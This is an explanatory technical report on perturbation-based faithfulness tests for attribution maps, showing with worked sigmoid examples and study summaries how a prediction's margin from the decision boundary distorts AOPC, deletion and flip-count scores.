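# How distance to the decision boundary distorts perturbation-based tests of explanations

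## How masking parts of an input is used to score an explanation

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "goldfish" or a hospital note "immediate care". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of learned parameters, and inspecting those parameters does not reveal why the network labeled a particular photograph "goldfish". An attribution map, a common kind of explanation for a single prediction, scores each part of the input (a pixel, an image region, a word, a time step) by its importance to that prediction. For images, the map is usually a heatmap laid over the picture. Dozens of methods produce such maps, and the maps often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation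 between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Anyone choosing among these methods needs to know how well each map reflects what the classifier used to reach its prediction. This property is called faithfulness, or fidelity. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, warn that papers use the same term for different formulas, so two "faithfulness" scores may measure different things. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is agreement with what a human reader would highlight.

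Human judgment cannot supply the correct explanation to test against. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car driving on a road. The classifier may have recognised the car by the road, and a map that correctly highlighted the road would then score poorly when compared with a box that a person had drawn around the car. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues) describes the situation as a paradox, because checking an explanation requires precise knowledge of how the model behaves, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge.

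### The masking test, step by step

The usual way around the problem is to remove the information in one region of the input and see how the classifier's output changes. If the region mattered to the prediction, the output should change.

1. Run the classifier on the intact input and note the predicted class and the output for that class.
2. Rank the parts of the input from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
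3. Mask the top-ranked part, run the classifier again, and record the output for the class it originally predicted.
4. Mask the next part as well, leaving the earlier ones masked, and record again. Repeat for a set number of steps.
5. Average the drops in output over the steps, and then over all the inputs in the test set.

If a map ranks the parts the classifier used highest, masking parts in ranked order should make the output fall early. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) ran this test on photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the top 100 squares, 15.7 percent of the image, with random values. They repeated the masking ten times to even out the randomness and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three collections.

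Masking can also mean painting a region grey, blurring it, or deleting a word. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested over 15 attribution methods and found that their ranking changed with the fill value. A masked input can look so unnatural that the classifier reacts to the damage itself.

The most common summary of the test is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Write x for the intact input, xₖ for the input after k steps of masking, f for the recorded output and N for the number of steps. Then

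AOPC = (1/N) × Σ [f(x) − f(xₖ)], summed over k = 1, …, N.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, supply a toy case that one can check by hand. A linear model adds up four features, each equal to 1, with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, so its output is 1.0. The true attribution map of a linear model is simply its weights. Masking the features in the order 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 produces drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and an AOPC of 0.75. A map that ranked the features exactly backwards would produce drops of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and an AOPC of 0.50. (The original formula of Samek and colleagues also counts the unmasked input as a step, with a drop of zero, and divides by N + 1. It lowers every score by the same proportion.)

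Several metrics related to AOPC are widely used. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels from most to least important, plot the class probability against the share removed, and take the area under the curve. A lower area is better. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. For text, DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the fall in probability after removing the words that the explanation selects, and sufficiency as the fall when the classifier sees only those words. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For maps that score every word, they average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words.

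Deletion and AOPC contain nearly the same information. If both use the same steps and the same output, the average height of the deletion curve equals f(x) minus AOPC. They differ when comparing inputs because the deletion score includes the starting probability f(x), while AOPC measures the average drop from it.

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) catalogues a related family of metrics that also check the sizes of the attribution scores. These metrics correlate the scores with the output changes or take the squared difference between the two.

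### History

The test began with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method whose developers checked their maps by flipping single pixels in black-and-white images. In 2015, Samek and colleagues extended the check to colour photographs and whole regions, and introduced AOPC to summarise the results. Petsiuk and colleagues added deletion and insertion in 2018, and DeYoung and colleagues included the idea in a shared text benchmark in 2019. Researchers still use much the same protocol. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), for example, applies it to models that interpret recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

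### What studies record as the output

The f in the formula can stand for either a logit or a probability. A logit is the raw score that a classifier's last layer produces for each class. The softmax function converts the logits, z, into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. For a yes-or-no question, a single logit z is enough, and the sigmoid function converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The logit then equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

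Petsiuk et al. and DeYoung et al. record the probability, while others record the logit or something close to it. *FaCT* (2025), which deletes learned visual concepts instead of pixels, tracks the logit of the target class. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports both AOPC and a log-odds score for text classifiers.

A test may also measure only whether the predicted class changed. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation metrics, lists a variant that counts how many features must be removed before the prediction changes. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan vehicle routes one stop at a time. In its tests, masking the location with the highest attribution changed the decision in about 47 to 52 percent of steps and lowered the log-probability of the original choice by roughly 6 to 8.

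Finally, some studies measure performance over a whole dataset. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) masks the top K percent of features in every test input and reports how much the task's main metric falls. When that metric is accuracy, an input contributes only if masking turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, so smaller changes in the model's output are not counted.

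Masking a feature can move the predicted class's logit and probability in opposite directions. Cai and colleagues show how softmax causes this. If there are two classes, and a feature raises the predicted class's logit by 1 and the other class's logit by 2, masking that feature lowers the predicted class's logit but raises its probability, because the other class's logit falls more.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives a milder example from real models. It compares two versions of KernelSHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution from many partly masked copies of a text. One version explains the probability and the other explains the log-odds. On all six decision models compared, each version had higher comprehensiveness than the other when comprehensiveness was measured in the output it explains. On one model, the probability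 version scored 0.541 in probability against 0.527 for the log-odds version, and 3.977 in log-odds against 4.018. The gaps are small and not statistically significant, so they are weak grounds for preferring either version, but they suggest that the choice of recorded output can determine which version scores higher when the two are close.

### Decision boundary, margin and saturation

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's two leading classes tie. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of the runner-up, so it is zero on the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin is proportional to the geometric distance from the boundary. This relationship is not exact for deep networks, but the margin is still usually used in place of distance because computing it takes a single run of the classifier, while finding the nearest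 point on the boundary requires a search.

With two classes, the margin alone determines the probability, through the same sigmoid curve. The curve is steep around a margin of zero and almost flat far from it. A probability is saturated when it is so near 0 or 1 that large changes in the logit barely change it. In Delaunay's illustration, the evidence for a class falls from +4.5 to +2.8 in log-odds, but the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. The same drop of 1.7 starting from +1.0 would lower the probability from 0.73 to 0.33.

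Delaunay found the effect in a text classifier given a note about a patient with sudden facial droop and slurred speech. The model gave "immediate" care a probability of 0.987. Several words indicated a stroke, so deleting any one of them changed the probability by less than 0.01. An attribution method that scores each word by this change ranked "glasses" and "insistence" among the five most important words, although both came from sentences irrelevant to the diagnosis.

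*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) warns that fidelity scores of this kind become uninformative when a model is extremely confident, because masking even important features hardly changes the output. The paper's own formula makes the problem worse by defining fidelity as one minus the relative change in output. Any explanation of such a model therefore scores near 1, although the paper's text interprets a score near 1 as a sign that masking noticeably changed the prediction.

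### What else can move the score

A confound is a factor other than the one under study that also affects the measurement. When a confound varies between two cases, a difference in their scores may come from the confound, the factor under study, or both.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a soft version of the masking test, in which each word is kept with a probability equal to its attribution score. A method that assigns higher scores on average therefore keeps more of the text. Its sufficiency score can improve because the classifier has more words to use, even if the attribution map ranks them no better. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power, chosen separately for each map, so that all methods keep the same expected share of words.

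The model being explained can also confound the score. Edin and colleagues compared the first linear model with a second, whose weights are 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The true map of the second model has an AOPC of 0.90, against 0.75 for that of the first. Both maps are perfect, but the scores differ because the second model concentrates its weight on one feature. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC across models. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* makes a similar comparison with its own performance drops, and interprets the larger drops of its proposed model as stronger faithfulness. That inference assumes that equally good maps would produce similar drops in both models.

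Inputs differ in the same way, even under a single model. Samek and colleagues found that attribution methods beat random masking by less on their two scene datasets than on photographs of objects, and pointed out that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. Cai and colleagues note that AOPC is also sensitive to the confidence of the original prediction.

Sample sensitivity is this report's general term for how far the model's output for an input moves under masking, whatever explanation chose the masked parts. A random baseline, the score from masking the same amount of the same input at random, gives a rough estimate of it. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.129 for maps drawn from a network's attention weights and 0.058 for random scores, so deleting arbitrary words produced nearly half the attention maps' score. For this reason, *EEG-Xplain*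 subtracts the AOPC of a random order from that of the attribution map.

The masking test was built to compare two maps of the same input under the same classifier, where sample sensitivity is the same for both. When scores are compared across inputs, or across groups of inputs such as classes or patients, a lower score may reflect a difference in the inputs rather than a worse explanation. Distance to the decision boundary is a likely cause, since the same loss of evidence changes a borderline probability much more than a saturated one.

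## Why the same explanation scores differently near and far from the decision boundary

We can work out the effect and its size by hand for a small classifier that answers a yes-or-no question. The classifier adds up evidence into a single logit z, which the sigmoid function converts into the probability of "yes". Three regions of the input contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the logit, and masking a region sets its contribution to zero. The rest of the input contributes a fixed amount b and is never masked, so z = b + 3 + 2 + 1 before any masking.

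Suppose two inputs differ only in b. In the near input, the unmasked remainder counts against "yes" (b = −5), so the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.731. In the far input, b = 0, so the logit is 6 and the probability is 0.998. With a single logit, the margin is the logit itself, which is 1 for the near input and 6 for the far one.

Both inputs have the same correct attribution map, because the three regions contribute the same amounts in each. Masking them in the correct order gives these results:

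| Regions masked | Near: logit | Near: probability | Near: drop | Far: logit | Far: probability | Far: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.731 | | 6 | 0.998 | |
| 3 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.612 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 3 and 2 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.713 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.266 |
| 3, 2 and 1 | −5 | 0.007 | 0.724 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Average (AOPC) | | | 0.683 | | | 0.270 |

A perfect map scores 0.683 on the input near the decision boundary and 0.270 on the far one. Masking in the worst possible order (1, 2, 3) gives 0.522 for the near input and 0.182 for the far one. The worst map for the near input therefore scores almost twice as high as the best map for the far input.

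The deletion metric leads to the same conclusion. The average height of the deletion curve, where lower is better, is 0.048 for the perfect map of the near input and 0.728 for the perfect map of the far input. Even the worst map of the near input, at 0.209, scores better than the perfect map of the far input.

Most of the gap appears at the first step. Masking the strongest region lowers both logits by 3. The near input goes from 1 to −2, across the steep part of the sigmoid curve, while the far input goes from 6 to 3, where the curve is almost flat. The far input's probability has more room to fall because it starts higher, but its logit must drop several units before the probability falls much.

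### In logits, the two inputs score the same

If the regions masked so far contribute c in total, masking them lowers the logit from z to z − c, so the drop is c and b cancels out. In the correct order, the drops are 3, 5 and 6 for both inputs, averaging 14/3, or about 4.67. In the worst order, they are 1, 3 and 6, averaging 10/3. The whole difference between 0.683 and 0.270 therefore comes from converting logits into probabilities.

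This equality holds because the classifier is additive, meaning each region contributes a fixed amount whatever the rest of the input contains. Deep networks need not be additive. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured how far several image classifiers depart from additivity. They masked about a quarter of an image by replacing every second patch in every second row with its average colour. They then compared the change in the logit from masking all these patches together with the sum of the changes from masking each one separately. In an additive model, the two are equal.

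VGG-16, an older network, showed few interactions between image parts more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more. Brendel and Bethge measured agreement by correlation, which can be high even when the logit drops being compared differ in size, so even the VGG-16 result does not establish that the drops were equal.

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proved that transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, cannot be additive except in trivial cases. A transformer combines words through attention, which takes a weighted average of the words' vectors. If a text consists of one word repeated, the average and the output stay the same however long the text is. An additive model would instead add the word's weight again at every repetition.

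The proof leaves out the position information that real transformers attach to each word, so Leemann and colleagues also ran experiments on unmodified models. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on artificial texts with a ten-word vocabulary and labels that followed an additive rule. When they tested the models on texts that repeated the word "perfect", the outputs stayed almost constant as the texts grew longer. Simple fully connected networks learned the rule well.

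Leemann and colleagues propose a formula that describes transformers better, in which the log-odds are the average of the words' values, weighted by each word's importance. Suppose that all words are equally important. If a text has two words with values 4 and 0, its log-odds are 2, and deleting the first word lowers them to 0. If the values are 4 and 4, the log-odds are 4, and deleting the first word changes nothing because the other word provides the same evidence. The drop is smaller for the text the model is more confident about, even when measured in logits. Recording logits removes the distortion caused by the sigmoid, but in a deep network the drop can still depend on the margin for other reasons, such as redundant evidence.

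### The drop peaks at half the removed evidence

The example might suggest that inputs closer to the boundary always score higher. That is wrong for inputs very close to it. Suppose masking removes evidence d from an input with margin m. With σ for the sigmoid function, the drop in probability is

drop = σ(m) − σ(m − d).

Raising m increases both terms, each at a rate equal to the curve's slope at that point. The slope is steepest at zero and falls off equally on both sides, so the drop grows as long as m is closer to zero than m − d is, and shrinks afterwards. The drop is largest when the two points are equally far from zero, at m = d/2. Masking then lowers the margin from d/2 to −d/2, across the steepest part of the curve, and the drop is 2σ(d/2) − 1.

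The table shows the drop for three amounts of removed evidence, and the AOPC of the perfect map, as b varies to move the margin from 0 to 6.

| Margin | Drop, d = 1 | Drop, d = 3 | Drop, d = 6 | AOPC of the perfect map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.231 | 0.453 | 0.498 | 0.481 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.612 | 0.724 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.612 | 0.863 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.453 | 0.905 | 0.730 |
| 4 | 0.029 | 0.251 | 0.863 | 0.609 |
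| 5 | 0.011 | 0.113 | 0.724 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.045 | 0.498 | 0.270 |

When masking removes 3 units of evidence, an input on the boundary and an input with a margin of 3 have the same drop, 0.453. The drop is largest at a margin of 1.5. AOPC averages the drop over several amounts of removed evidence, and for the perfect map it peaks at a margin of about 2.1. An input on the boundary scores only 0.481 with a perfect map, which is lower than the near input's score with its worst map.

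The amount of masking therefore affects which inputs score highest. Inputs close to the boundary score highest under light masking, which removes little evidence, while moderately confident inputs score highest under heavy masking. Far beyond the peak, the drop shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each further unit of margin. This calculation holds d, the amount of evidence removed, fixed. In real data, an input may be confident because it contains more evidence, and masking may then remove more of it.

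### Margin and distance are different quantities

These calculations all use the margin, which usually stands in for distance to the decision boundary. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) distinguishes the two. Both are zero on the boundary, but the margin is measured in the network's output and the distance in input space.

Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well the margin stands in for distance to the decision boundary. A deep classifier's last layer is linear, so in the space of features that this layer receives, the distance to the boundary between two classes is exactly the difference between their logits divided by the distance between their weight vectors. If the weight vectors of every pair of classes are equally far apart, the margin is proportional to the distance to the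 boundary in feature space, but a similar relationship isn't guaranteed in pixel space.

Ngnawé and colleagues estimated distance in pixels by searching for the smallest change that would alter the prediction, for 10,000 test images per network. The correlation between this distance and the margin reached 0.86, but it was much weaker in two networks. All of these networks had been adversarially trained to withstand small malicious changes to their input. The result therefore does not apply to ordinary networks, in which almost every image lies very close to the boundary.

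An input's exact distance to the decision boundary is not enough to predict how it will respond to masking. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) uses a curved boundary in two dimensions to show that random disturbances can push one point across more easily than another at the same shortest distance, because the boundary bends differently around each. Masking also moves an input in particular directions, which might not include the direction of the shortest path to the boundary.

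For masking scores, the margin is the more useful quantity because the recorded probability depends on the input only through the logits. With more than two classes, however, the margin no longer determines the probability, and even a large margin can leave the probability unsaturated. A margin of 6 over the runner-up gives a probability of 0.998 with two classes, but only 0.288 with 1,000 classes if all the others tie with the runner-up.

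### A small margin is needed for a flip

The margin also affects tests that record only whether masking changes the predicted class (a flip). When the regions are masked in the correct order, the near input flips at the first step. The far input reaches a tie only after all three regions are masked, whatever the order, so counting the steps to a flip does not distinguish its best map from its worst.

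Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a general version of this. Let γ be the margin of the intact input, and let Δ be the list of changes that a perturbation makes to the logits, one per class. If the perturbation flips the prediction, then

γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The theorem requires no assumption about the classifier, so it covers deep networks and any kind of masking.

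Before the perturbation, the predicted class leads every rival by at least γ. For a rival to catch up, the rise in its logit plus the fall in the predicted class's logit must be at least γ. The sum of two numbers' absolute values is at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, and including the other classes cannot make ‖Δ‖ smaller, so ‖Δ‖ must be at least γ/√2. The bound is tight when one logit falls by as much as the other rises.

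If an input's margin exceeds the bound, its prediction cannot flip, however good or bad the map used to choose the masked regions. A smaller margin does not guarantee a flip, because the perturbation may barely change the logits or may change them in the predicted class's favour.

Kalita and Singh then tested which images flip under six mild changes: a 2-degree rotation, slight changes in brightness and contrast, faint noise, light blur and JPEG compression. They used seven pretrained networks, four datasets and three random seeds, for 84 runs of 1,000 images each. For the convolutional networks, the size of the logit change was almost uncorrelated with the margin (rank correlation −0.02), so the logits of confident and borderline images changed by similar amounts, as they do for the near and far inputs. Most flips were in images with small margins.

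They also used the theorem to identify predictions that are unlikely to flip. They measured the logit changes on 1,000 separate images, set a threshold that the change should exceed on at most 5 percent of new images, and certified every test image whose margin was above it. On average, the rule certified 23.2 percent of images, and 0.02 percent of all images were both certified and flipped. In the worst run, 0.3 percent were. The certified share ranged from 1.2 percent for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, to 63.5 percent for transformers on the sharper images of STL-10.

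These changes are much gentler than masking, and they do not target the regions the classifier relied on. The theorem still applies to masking, but the near-zero correlation may not, because masking the most important regions could change the logits more when there is more evidence to remove.

Language models show a similar concentration of flips. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models (4 to 32 billion parameters) on 3,360 multiple-choice questions in French. They edited each question by dropping apostrophes, removing accents or adding keyboard typos, at low intensity (2.5 to 5 percent of the words) and high intensity (5 to 10 percent). For each model, they sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly into four equal groups by margin, the gap in probability between the two most likely answers.

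If flips were unrelated to margin, a quarter of the changes from a correct to an incorrect answer would fall in the lowest-margin group. The share was between 63 and 97 percent, depending on the model and the intensity of the edits. Such flips occurred on only 1.6 to 5.3 percent of all questions, so a count of flips mainly reflects a small and unrepresentative set of inputs.

Typos also differ from masking, but Yu and colleagues ran a control closer to masking, in which they deleted the edited words. Deletion lowered the correct answer's lead, measured in log scores, by a further 0.15 to 0.85 on average. They do not report how the flips from deletion were distributed across the four groups.

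### Biased comparisons between groups

The effect can bias comparisons between groups of inputs, let a few sensitive inputs dominate an average, and reverse the ranking of two explanation methods.

A difference in margins between two groups is enough to bias a comparison between them. Suppose a classifier has a perfect map for every input, 80 percent of cat images resemble the near input, and 80 percent of dog images resemble the far input. The average AOPC is then 0.600 for cats and 0.352 for dogs. Someone comparing the averages would conclude that the method explains dog images badly.

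Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, measured a bias of this kind in a pedestrian detector applied to images from moving vehicles. Florez-Zela took 300 detections from each of two datasets, PIE and JAAD, and divided them into thirds by the detector's confidence. Florez-Zela then explained each detection with D-RISE, a version of RISE for object detectors, and scored the resulting saliency maps by the area under the deletion curve.

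The area was strongly correlated with the strength of the detection before any masking, with rank correlations of 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. In PIE, the average area was 0.083 for the least confident third of detections and 0.200 for the most confident third. The corresponding areas in JAAD were 0.039 and 0.161. A lower area is better, so the most confident detections appeared to have the least faithful explanations. EigenCAM, which computes its maps without masking, showed a similar overall correlation of 0.74 between area and initial detection strength, so the pattern is not peculiar to D-RISE.

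Much of this trend arises because the deletion curves start at different heights. Dividing the average area by the average starting strength removes most of the rise, giving 0.25, 0.22 and 0.27 for the thirds of PIE, from least to most confident, and 0.17, 0.15 and 0.22 for those of JAAD. AOPC instead subtracts the area from the starting strength, which gives 0.26 for the least confident third of PIE and 0.54 for the most confident, so the confident detections would have scored better. The same deletion curves therefore support opposite conclusions, and neither score is good evidence about the quality of the maps.

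To deal with this problem, Florez-Zela compared detections from the two datasets only when their starting strengths were similar. In the three middle ranges of strength, PIE's area was still larger by 0.034 to 0.048. Starting strength cannot easily explain those gaps, although differences in the pedestrians' size or visibility might.

Matching inputs in this way assumes that explanation quality does not depend on the margin, but it may. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) compared repeated runs of SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, on the same predictions. The runs generally disagreed more for predictions with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those above 0.9 or below 0.1, although one dataset showed the reverse for several types of model. Two runs that rank the features differently cannot both be right, so maps of borderline inputs may often be worse, even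 though the masking test gives many of them higher scores. A raw difference in scores between groups can therefore combine the effects of quality and margin, and these effects can be in opposite directions.

### Averages dominated by sensitive inputs

Comparing two methods on the same set of inputs avoids the problem of unequal groups, but some inputs still affect the result more than others. Suppose method A ranks the regions perfectly on the near input and in the worst order on the far input, while method B does the opposite. Both methods have an average drop of 4 in logits, but in probabilities the average drop is 0.433 for A and 0.396 for B. A scores higher because the gap between the best and worst orders is 0.161 on the near input and 0.087 on the far one.

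The imbalance grows quickly with confidence. For an input with a margin of 10, the best order scores 0.0085 and the worst 0.0063, a gap of about 0.002. One near input can therefore affect the average as much as 73 such inputs. A method could rank the regions of all 73 in the worst order and still get the same average score as a method that ranked them perfectly, by doing better on the near input. Many classifiers are highly confident on most of their test inputs, so an average over thousands of inputs may depend largely on a small minority of them.

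Inputs that barely affect the average can still be important. A hospital, for example, might care most about how its classifier reaches its confident decisions, because staff are more likely to act on those without checking them.

### Reversed rankings

The margin can determine which of two methods scores higher, even when both explain the same input. Each row below is one possible ranking of the three regions.

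| Masking order | Average logit drop, either input | AOPC, near | AOPC, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 4.67 | 0.683 | 0.270 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 4.33 | 0.673 | 0.220 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 4.33 | 0.633 | 0.260 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3.67 | 0.599 | 0.186 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3.67 | 0.546 | 0.206 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3.33 | 0.522 | 0.182 |

The orders 3, 1, 2 and 2, 3, 1 each differ from the correct one by one swap of neighbours, and they tie when scored in logits. On the near input, 3, 1, 2 scores better, at 0.673 against 0.633. On the far input it scores worse, at 0.220 against 0.260. The orders 2, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 2 also tie in logits, and their ranking also reverses between the two inputs.

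The reversal happens because the sigmoid curve gives the steps different weights on the two inputs. The order 3, 1, 2 has removed one more unit of evidence than 2, 3, 1 after the first step, and one unit less after the second. On the near input, the extra unit at the first step takes the logit from −1 to −2 and lowers the probability by 0.150, while the missing unit at the second step leaves the probability only 0.029 higher. On the far input, the first step falls on the flat part of the curve, so the extra unit lowers the probability by only 0.029, while the missing unit at the second step leaves it 0.150 higher. For inputs near the boundary, the test therefore mostly rewards finding the single strongest region, whereas for inputs far from it, the test rewards finding the regions whose combined removal brings the probability down.

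Saturation can also reverse rankings of classifiers. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), an initial analysis of deletion curves ranked deepfake detectors in the opposite order to every other metric.

In an additive classifier, the margin can change the ranking of two maps of the same input only if each map has removed more evidence than the other at some step. A perfect map never loses, whatever the margin, because at every step it has removed at least as much evidence as any alternative. But real attribution methods are all imperfect, and two methods of similar quality are likely to produce maps that meet this condition. The choice between them can then depend on how confident the classifier was on the test inputs.

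## How much saliency scores vary from image to image

If the margin affects real masking scores as strongly as it does in the small classifier, the scores of different attribution methods should rise and fall together from one image to the next. Most evaluations report only an average per method, which hides any such pattern. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) was apparently the first systematic study of scores for individual images. In its tests, the ranking of methods varied so much between images that the averages were a poor guide to which method best explains a given image.

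They worked with saliency maps, as attribution maps of images are usually called. Their statistics came from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests, where researchers also have no correct answer to check a score against. They could not show that a metric measures faithfulness, but they could check whether it gives consistent results, as any valid metric must.

### The experiment

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the ten classes of tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. It classified 86 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly. They explained its predictions with four methods:

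- Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in it (the size of the gradient).
- Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value.
- Deep Taylor decomposition passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer.
- DeepSHAP estimates each pixel's contribution relative to a set of reference images.

They also included an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using the network, so a good metric should rank it last.

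For AOPC, they recorded the probability as they masked up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels. They started with the most relevant pixels, as is usual, and then repeated the test starting with the least relevant, where a smaller drop is better. A third metric masks pixels individually and correlates each pixel's attribution score with the drop it causes. They ran every test with two fills for the masked pixels, the dataset's average colour and random colours.

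The method with the best average score depended on which pixels were replaced first and with what colour. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient × input scored best with the average colour and DeepSHAP with random colours. When the least relevant were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best. With 10,000 images, the averages were very precise, but the scores of individual images varied widely around them.

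### Two kinds of agreement

Tomsett and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. Inter-rater reliability treats the images as raters and measures how much they agree on the ranking of the saliency methods. Inter-method reliability measures whether images that score high under one method also score high under the others.

The additive classifier from the previous section illustrates both. Suppose four images contain the same three regions, which contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the logit, but have margins of 1, 5, 6 and 7. On each image, one method ranks the regions correctly (3, 2, 1), another swaps the last two (3, 1, 2), and the third ranks them in the worst order (1, 2, 3). The table gives the AOPC in probabilities, with each method's rank on that image in brackets.

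| Image | Margin | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.683 (1) | 0.673 (2) | 0.522 (3) |
| 2 | 5 | 0.443 (1) | 0.283 (3) | 0.366 (2) |
| 3 | 6 | 0.182 (3) | 0.270 (1) | 0.220 (2) |
| 4 | 7 | 0.134 (1) | 0.111 (2) | 0.096 (3) |

Krippendorff's alpha measures inter-rater reliability:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image ranks the methods alike and about 0 if the rankings are random. A negative value indicates systematic disagreement.

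For rankings without ties, the disagreement between two ranks is the square of their difference. Method A has ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1. Three of the six pairs of images differ by 2, so the squared differences add up to 12. The totals for B and C are 8 and 4, so the observed disagreement is 24 divided by 18 pairs, or 1.33. The disagreement expected by chance is the average over all pairs of the twelve ranks in the table, whatever their method, which is 1.45. Alpha is 1 − 1.33/1.45, or 0.08, so the ranking of the methods varies from image to image almost as much as expected by chance.

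Tomsett and colleagues measured inter-method reliability as Spearman's rank correlation between the scores of two methods, averaged over all pairs of methods. In the table, the scores in every column fall from image 1 to image 4, so every correlation is 1. The margins guarantee this, because even the worst map of each image outscores the best map of the next.

If all four images had a margin of 1 and the maps stayed the same, alpha would still be 0.08, but the average correlation would fall to −0.46. The perfect correlation in the table therefore comes from the margins, not the quality of the maps.

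Alpha compares methods within an image, so it cannot detect an effect that raises or lowers all of an image's scores together. A low alpha may mean only that the methods are about equally good. But if the inter-method correlation is also high, the scores depend more on the image than on the method.

Both kinds of agreement are desirable in psychological testing, but high inter-method reliability is ambiguous for a saliency metric. It may arise because every method explains the same images well, or because the metric's scores depend on the image regardless of the explanation.

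### Low alpha, higher correlation

The alphas for the four saliency methods, without the edge detector, were low throughout:

| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often treat an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. Including the edge detector raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48, because it scored poorly on most images. Alpha therefore also depends on how much the compared methods differ in quality.

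The inter-method correlations were higher for the standard AOPC test, in which the most relevant pixels are masked first. They averaged between 0.47 and 0.67, depending on the number of masked pixels and the fill. The 0.67 came from the same setting as the alpha of 0.37. For the single-pixel correlation, the average was 0.13 to 0.18. Switching the fill to random colours lowered the alpha of AOPC by about two thirds but had much less effect on the inter-method correlations. Images that scored high under one method still tended to score high under the others, even when the ranking of the methods was no longer consistent across images.

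A strong image effect would produce this combination, and the margin is a plausible source of that effect. The network gave 59 percent of the test images a probability above 0.99, where the sigmoid calculation predicts small drops. This is an interpretation, because Tomsett and colleagues did not measure margins or report how the scores of individual images varied with confidence.

They also compared the two masking orders. For each method, they correlated the AOPC from masking the most relevant pixels first with the AOPC from masking the least relevant first. A good map should produce a large drop in the first test and a small one in the second, so the correlation should be negative if the scores reflect quality. All five correlations were positive, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Unless one score's sign was reversed beforehand, images with large drops in one test tended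 to have large drops in the other. This pattern is a form of sample sensitivity, although something other than the margin could cause it.

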